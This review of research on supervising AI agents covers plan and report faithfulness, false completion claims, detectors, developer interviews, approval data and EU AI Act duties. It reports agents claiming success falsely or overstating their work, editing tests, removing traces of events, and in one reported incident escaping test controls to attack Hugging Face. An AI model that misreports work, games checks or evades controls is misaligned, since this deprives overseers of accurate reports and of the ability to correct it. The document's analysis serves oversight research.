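| Closing report | The agent's model, after the run | Most actions, abandoned approaches and remaining risks | The log and the final state |
| Second model's summary | Another model that reads some of the other three | Anything missing from what it read, and anything it drops | The material it read, and the final state |

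A trace often mixes these without labelling them. The pizza log's mistake, for example, came to light only in the cart itself.

An account is faithful if it matches both what the agent did and what caused the agent to do it. The log and the final state can be used to check the first, but they don't record causes, so checking the second requires an experiment.

### Plans and final reports in real coding sessions

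*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, logs and closing reports in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Software sorted the 355,942 logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A language model picked out the steps agents said they would take and the claims in their final messages, and the researchers sorted these into the same six types. They could compare a plan with a log in 2,646 sessions.

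On average, agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps. The true figure could be higher, because a plan to run the tests counts as carried out if the agent ran any command. It could also be lower, because in a hand-checked sample, the agent had never stated about a fifth of the planned steps.

Dropping steps was not clearly a sign of bad work. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when it had strayed further from its plan, although the estimate is also compatible with a moderate effect in either direction (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This may be a problem for displaced transparency, under which agents report only departures from the plan, because coding agents might have to report departures often and most of the reports might not matter.

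#### Drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether closing reports resemble the plan more than the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes the edit, never runs the tests, and then reports the edit and a successful test run. Both steps in the report appear, in order, in the plan, but only one of the two appears in the log. The score for drift is the difference between these shares:

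2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

A positive score means the report fits the plan better. The median was zero, and 39% of sessions scored above zero. Scores rose as the work departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). The researchers interpret this as a tendency for reports to reflect plans that the agents had abandoned.

Part of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the score cannot be positive. The more the plan and the log differ, the higher the score can be. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but this does not remove the problem. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions would show how much drift remains.

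#### How little of the log a report mentions

The reports referred to 9.4% of logged actions on average, mostly because they were short. The method could match each claim to only one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so it could cover at most 4 ÷ 59, or about 7%. Reports also don't need to list every file an agent opened.

One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but its log contained no command to create one.

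### False claims of completion

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and permission to run commands. One researcher, who did not own the agent called Ash, gave it a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its local email setup. It then announced that the reset was complete and the secret deleted. Its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there, because the reset had only cut off Ash's own access.

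In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents declared tasks complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers set out to find failures, not to estimate how often they happen, so the rates have to come from other studies.

#### Customer-service agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers' requests, such as refunds and flight changes. A program checks each run by comparing the final database with the required result. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success.

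If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the success claims a supervisor read would be false (616 false claims ÷ 8,762 total claims). False claims of success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

False claims made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Having a second party who can check the system may discourage false claims or expose them sooner, but only one set of tasks had this feature, and it differed from the rest in other ways too.

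#### Coding agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58% involved inaccurate reporting by the agent. Episodes became less common overall during the period, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. The method misses any false report that the developer believed.

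In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or if the evidence contradicted it, so some of these claims may have been true.

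They also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It counted 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It blamed a missing message on a test mode that does show the message |
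| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" when the health check covered the old one |

(Some claims belong to more than one type.)

Much of the work behind these claims was real. The agent that used the wrong branch had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. A supervisor who sampled its work would have found it good, but the one fact that mattered was where the changes had gone. After challenging a claim, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort it out. The agent's recorded work on each challenged claim averaged 12.7 minutes, though half of the cases took under six.

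Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Tang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used sessions from SWE-chat, so their results don't independently confirm one another. The developers whose sessions are in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and company projects may look different.

### Accurate reports that leave things out

A report can mislead without containing a false claim. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which an agent repairing Django, a framework for building websites, noticed a risk. On some sites, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's progress reports never explained this risk.

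Xu and colleagues measured such gaps in 37 repair tasks. At four points in each run, a language model drew facts from the full record and turned them into questions, 4,799 in all. A model then tried to answer them from different materials:

| What the reader had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal had displayed | 73.6% |
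| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The full record was bound to do well, because the questions came from it and the researchers removed those it could not help answer. The low score for reports is more informative. Even on questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the reader scored 55.3% from reports and 91.4% from the full record. The gap was still 35 points at the end of 30 successful repairs, so failed work does not explain it. The readers were models, however, and people might skim the same material and learn less from it.

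Two human annotators estimated that most of the missing information (55% and 59%) concerned things that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding another bare mention made no detectable difference, but adding evidence from the run did. A supervisor learns little from "ran some extra checks" without the names and results of the checks.

When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A supervisor could therefore learn most of this by asking, but only after suspecting there was something to ask about.

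### Stated reasoning and the real cause

An agent's stated reasons are harder to test than its claims about actions. The usual method is to change something that might influence the model and check whether the change appears in its reasoning. An experimenter could run the aquarium task many times and add "I expect to save about $100" to the request in half of the runs. If the answers moved towards $100 in those runs but the model's reasoning included only ticket prices, the reasoning would have left out a cause.

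The test works only for influences that the experimenter thought to plant. It also works in only one direction, because a model may mention the $100 even if the figure made no difference. And it needs repeated runs, so a supervisor with one finished run cannot use it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research from 2023 in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers.

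An agent's written reasoning can be faithful to how it reached a conclusion and still be bad. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, the model with the most false claims in Advani's customer-service runs, wrote out its thinking before it replied. In the runs with false claims, it argued that the requested action should have worked and did not check whether it had. This reasoning may well have caused the false claim. A supervisor who read it would then have had an accurate account of how the model went wrong, but one that made the conclusion look well supported.

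Supervisors may not see the agent's reasoning at all. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any separate thinking text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that the logs held summaries of the reasoning.

### Checking during the run and afterwards

These faults affect live and after-action accounts differently. A live message often describes something that nobody can check yet. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added database setup code and said this would ensure the necessary tables existed. The user could test the claim only by restarting the server, which produced the same errors as before. Someone watching that run would have had to trust the claim or stop the work to test it. Checking every such claim would use up the time that delegation was meant to save.

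Unreported facts also build up over a run. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the average number of facts the reports had not conveyed rose from 9.4 at the first of the four points to 22.3 at the last, and most of those missing at the end dated from earlier stages of the run. But the reports did not become steadily less informative. Answers based on the reports were less accurate than the agents' own by 47 percentage points at the second point, where the gap was widest, and by 36 at the last.

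After the run, a supervisor can compare the agent's account with the complete log and the results. But by then the agent has also had the chance to turn a series of attempts into a coherent story. The day after the email incident, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Its public post included the line "Nuclear options work", which would have misled readers because the email was still in the mailbox.

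Live commentary at least comes before the agent knows the outcome. If the interface saves it, a reviewer can compare what the agent expected with what it later claimed, much as after-action review does with a supervisor's own predictions.

### Remedies and their limits

#### Writing the report from the log

One remedy is to base the report on the recorded run, so it depends less on what the agent chose to mention. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the agents' reports using the full record, at about the same total length. On the subset they tested, accuracy on their questions rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. The gain shows that the original reports wasted space, but accuracy at that length was still about 25 percentage points short of 100%.

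Telling the model to focus on the kinds of facts that reports usually omit gave no detectable further gain. Adding a summary to the original reports and allowing it to be long helped more, but this gives supervisors more to read.

Ordinary software could instead list the logged actions without using a model, which would prevent invented actions. This would not have caught the agent that used the wrong branch, because that agent's log showed a successful upload. Only someone who knew where the changes were supposed to go would recognize the entry as a fault.

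#### Checking the final state

Checking the result itself catches many false claims, as Ash's owner found, but a supervisor has to check where the effect should appear. Ash's local setup had been wiped, so a check there would have supported its claim, but the provider's website showed that the claim was false.

Automatic checks need someone to define the right result in advance. tau2-bench specifies it for every task, but few supervisors could do so for an open-ended request. A check can also test the wrong thing, like the health check on the old version of the software.

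The final state may not show what happened before it was reached either. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports security trials in which agents removed or overwrote traces of an event that independent file logs had recorded. State checks therefore work best alongside a log that the agent cannot edit.

#### Tying claims to evidence

Interfaces that link claims to evidence make a report quicker to check, but the linked evidence can be real and still support only a narrower claim. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one agent tested a plugin by itself with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. A link to the test would have shown a real pass, but only with the stand-in.

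Yang and colleagues propose that an agent should state, for each claim, which version it concerns, under what conditions it was checked and what remains unchecked. For the plugin, the agent would report the result of the isolated test and add that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such wording changes what supervisors do. They also warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims could teach them to claim less and so leave out real progress.

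Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about an outcome if the log contains no action that verified it. This would have flagged the "passing" tests that the agent never ran, but it would have missed the plugin, because the log did contain a verifying action.

#### Asking a second model

A second model can compare a report with a long log faster than a person can, but it may accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check claims, and it accepted 66 of a sample of 99, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

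Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from true ones. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to take confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple statistical program that counted words and phrases did better. When each method could send 10% of runs to a person, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best model caught 13%. But half of the runs the program flagged were fine, and it did much worse on types of task it had not seen.

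Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. They also gave the same model a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The published rates imply these counts for 2,356 claims, of which 484 were unfaithful:

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
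| One-line request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

Even with the one-line request, the model found 60% of the unfaithful claims, which suggests that a newer model may explain part of the improvement over Advani's judges. The tasks and questions also differed, so the comparison is loose. The researchers caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and that agents trained to pass it might learn to evade it.

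FaithDetector also checks only the claims a report makes. If every sentence in the Django agent's report had been accurate, the report would have passed even without mentioning the server error.

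## What supervisors of working agents look at

In most experiments, researchers decide what participants will look at, whereas people doing their own work choose for themselves. Usage data, interviews and observation each reveal something different about those choices. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, approves two commands, glances at the test results and accepts the change without noticing a faulty file. Usage data would record the approvals but not whether the developer read the commands. In an interview, the developer could explain that they usually accept a change if the tests pass, but could not mention the file they missed. A researcher in the room might see both the glance and the missed file, but could watch only a few people.

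### Interviews with developers

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. They described four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and sometimes another team had set it up |
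| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small parts, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Skimmed the agent's actions or reasoning, and stopped it if necessary | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to redirect |
| Later review | Read the changed code, ran tests and asked for fixes | They had not written the code, and each fix could alter other parts of it |

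Two of the four take place before the agent starts, broadly in line with displaced transparency. Developers also asked for reasons at this stage. For example, one would ask the agent why it wanted two classes (units of code) or why it had arranged the folders a certain way.

#### Why they rarely watched live

Most participants never set out to read the agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had already split their work into small tasks. Each run was short and simple enough that they could glance at it or wait for the result. Participants did not give this explanation directly.

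Participants mentioned two problems that would make watching less worthwhile. One said the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded so confident that you could not tell when. Another found that redirecting the agent did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, change the instructions and start again.

Watching an agent saves little time when a mistake means restarting the run. If one in five ten-minute runs goes wrong at the halfway point, someone who watches all five and stops the failed one spends 45 minutes to save five minutes of the agent's time. Watching is worthwhile only if the agent could do something harmful or hard to undo.

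Some developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things they had not asked for. Developers can notice these signs without reading what the agent writes, but a short run can also contain errors.

When people watch an agent live, the display may make it harder to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users, with the agent's written plan shown beside its live actions. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions. Supervision still helped, largely because participants often took the safe option of ending the task unfinished when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

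#### What they checked instead

Participants talked about reviewing the agent's work afterward more than any other kind of oversight. How thoroughly they reviewed it depended on the job. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

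Many supervisors took shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. A developer who approves the plan and never looks at the log would not know which steps were missing.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This works only if the agent cannot change the tests. The hypothetical coding agent did change them when it altered the date on the invoice.

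Developers also made spot checks. They looked for missing files, skimmed the names and inputs of new functions, or read the agent's summary. One developer checked that the agent's actions matched its stated reasons, which can reveal a contradiction but not a bad reason that the agent followed. For large changes, another asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through the code. This after-action explanation, produced on request, let the developer see whether the main parts were connected correctly.

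Participants relied most on trust in areas they knew least. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another was more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but the interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), oversight often lapsed without the user noticing, and people cannot describe such lapses to an interviewer.

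The sample was also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The other five described similar experiences. Most participants could use agents without worrying about the cost, and they delegated fairly small tasks. Someone who leaves an agent running for hours may need to monitor it in ways that these developers did not.

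People's predictions of how they would supervise an agent may be less reliable than their accounts of how they have supervised one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed 365 responses about how people would deal with an agent's failure. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it were more likely to suggest changing its instructions or checking more of its work by hand.

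### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agent and then examines the results and logs, rather than watching the agent continuously. Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.

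In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to find each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed.

The agent's answer looked reasonable, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached it. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, by contrast, people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A supervisor who checks only the answer or only the process can miss errors in the other.

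#### A quick check with a definite purpose

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If this doesn't happen, something is wrong with the data or with how the agent has used it.

This is a spot check, but more precise than looking for anything odd in a summary. The researcher knows what a correct graph must look like and can check the agent's graph in seconds without reading its explanation. A designer could ask experts in other fields for similar checks and put them at the top of the record.

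Some errors don't show up in the graph. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can be one video frame away from the movement it describes. The code still runs normally and the graph looks plausible, so finding the error requires a separate check that the labels line up with the video.

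#### How much to specify

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left more choices to the agent, which made its assumptions easier to see. Detailed instructions could supply so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

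An ordinary supervisor wants the right answer rather than a fair test of the agent, so would usually prefer the detailed instructions. But writing them takes time and requires already knowing the method. The developers described this difficulty in joint planning.

Reading everything afterwards is a poor alternative because it takes so long. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 238 words a minute, reading them would take about 30 minutes.

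The fieldwork shows in detail how a check can succeed or fail, which is hard to learn from interviews, but it covers too few cases, all from one laboratory, to show how often either happens. The team's job was also unusual in that it had to find out how agents went wrong. A biologist who only needed the flies' average speed would have had less reason to check how a plausible number was produced.

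### Usage data on approvals and interruptions

Usage data covers far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
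| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. As the company acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more of their input. People who go on to use the product hundreds of times may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.

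People may also interrupt an agent without having watched it closely. In 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a person could notice a stuck agent at a glance. The most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical information or a correction. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified these reasons. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data cannot show whether they followed those turns carefully or ignored them.

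Turn length may help reconcile these figures with the interviews. Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, so users could often step in between turns without monitoring the agent during them. This is harder with long turns, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The agent also gave supervisors an opportunity and a reason to look at its work by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. However, an agent that does not recognise its own mistake will not stop to ask about it, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

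#### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action. It takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. The rate alone cannot show that, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue or habit, although testers who got through more requests may have been less careful to begin with.

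An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so for this kind of command, human approval added little to the automatic check.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the classifier the default. The study used clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier can recognise more easily than sensible-looking commands the user would not have wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

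Users treated plans differently, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission requests, perhaps because a plan arrives when they are ready to make a decision and describes the work in terms that matter to them. But users may have rejected some plans only because they wanted more detail or had changed their minds, so the figure does not show how many faulty plans they caught.

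### Preventing problems and correcting them

Oversight might reduce the number of problematic actions or help people correct them, and an experiment can separate these two effects. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies by having 48 people supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

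The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening did not improve as much.

Planning can reduce harm without making supervisors any better at correcting the problems that remain. Suppose 40 of 100 runs include a problematic action and supervisors correct a quarter of those, leaving 30 uncorrected. If planning reduces the 40 to 20 and supervisors still correct a quarter, 15 remain uncorrected, half as many as before.

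In the aquarium task, the agent guessed a youth price halfway through the run, and a better plan would not necessarily have helped the family notice. Comments from participants in the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people needed to recognise when their judgement was called for, as well as have the right controls. Unlike a stop button, a message such as "This price is a guess. Do you want to continue?" would make it clear that their judgement was needed.

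### Reviewing the Hugging Face incident

Supervisors discover some failures only after the agents have finished. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

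OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after identifying the agents. Two outside research organisations published theirs on the same day: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. The record they faced was enormous. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had

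3 × 6 × 8 × 3,600 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 7.4 seconds

for each item. That is enough time to read about 29 words, and it leaves none for the agents' individual transcripts. Nobody could review a record of this size by reading it from beginning to end, so the findings depend on how the investigators chose what to read.

After-action explanations also depend on which dates the review covers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that OpenAI defined the incident as covering 7 to 13 July. The version of the report on Redwood Research's website lists 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope. Earlier days can matter because a failure's cause may come well before its visible effects.

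Outside readers also had to rely on the investigators to judge what OpenAI withheld. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. That is more reassuring than OpenAI's word alone, but readers cannot check it.

A fuller investigation would need to rerun the models as well as read the logs, because logs do not record causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models to reproduce their behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for signs of similar incidents.

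An organisation that waits until something goes wrong to ask for access to an agent's logs is unlikely to get it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations adopt an agent only if they are given access to its logs and the right to an independent assessment. They also recommend deciding in advance who can stop the agent and who can demand a review.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that compares ticket prices would not normally count as high-risk. Articles 12 to 14 cover logs, information and human oversight:

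| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12: Logs | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works | Whether the log should include the system's reasons for its actions |
| 13: Information | Organisations using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly. They must receive instructions covering its abilities, limits, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs | Whether a supervisor should receive an explanation of each run |
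| 14: Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, detect faults, stay aware of the risk of overreliance, override its output and stop it | How closely they should watch, and which messages they should see |

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a later law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as machinery.

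Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between these duties and the shortcuts developers take. A supervisor who judges an agent only by its plan and test results may struggle to detect the unusual behaviour that Article 14 requires supervisors to notice. The pressure to work quickly will remain, so employers would have to give supervisors time for the checks the law requires.

Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, saying they would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but its experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, supports it. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not generally require approval of each action. An employer could test whether its oversight is effective by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting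 how many supervisors refuse it.
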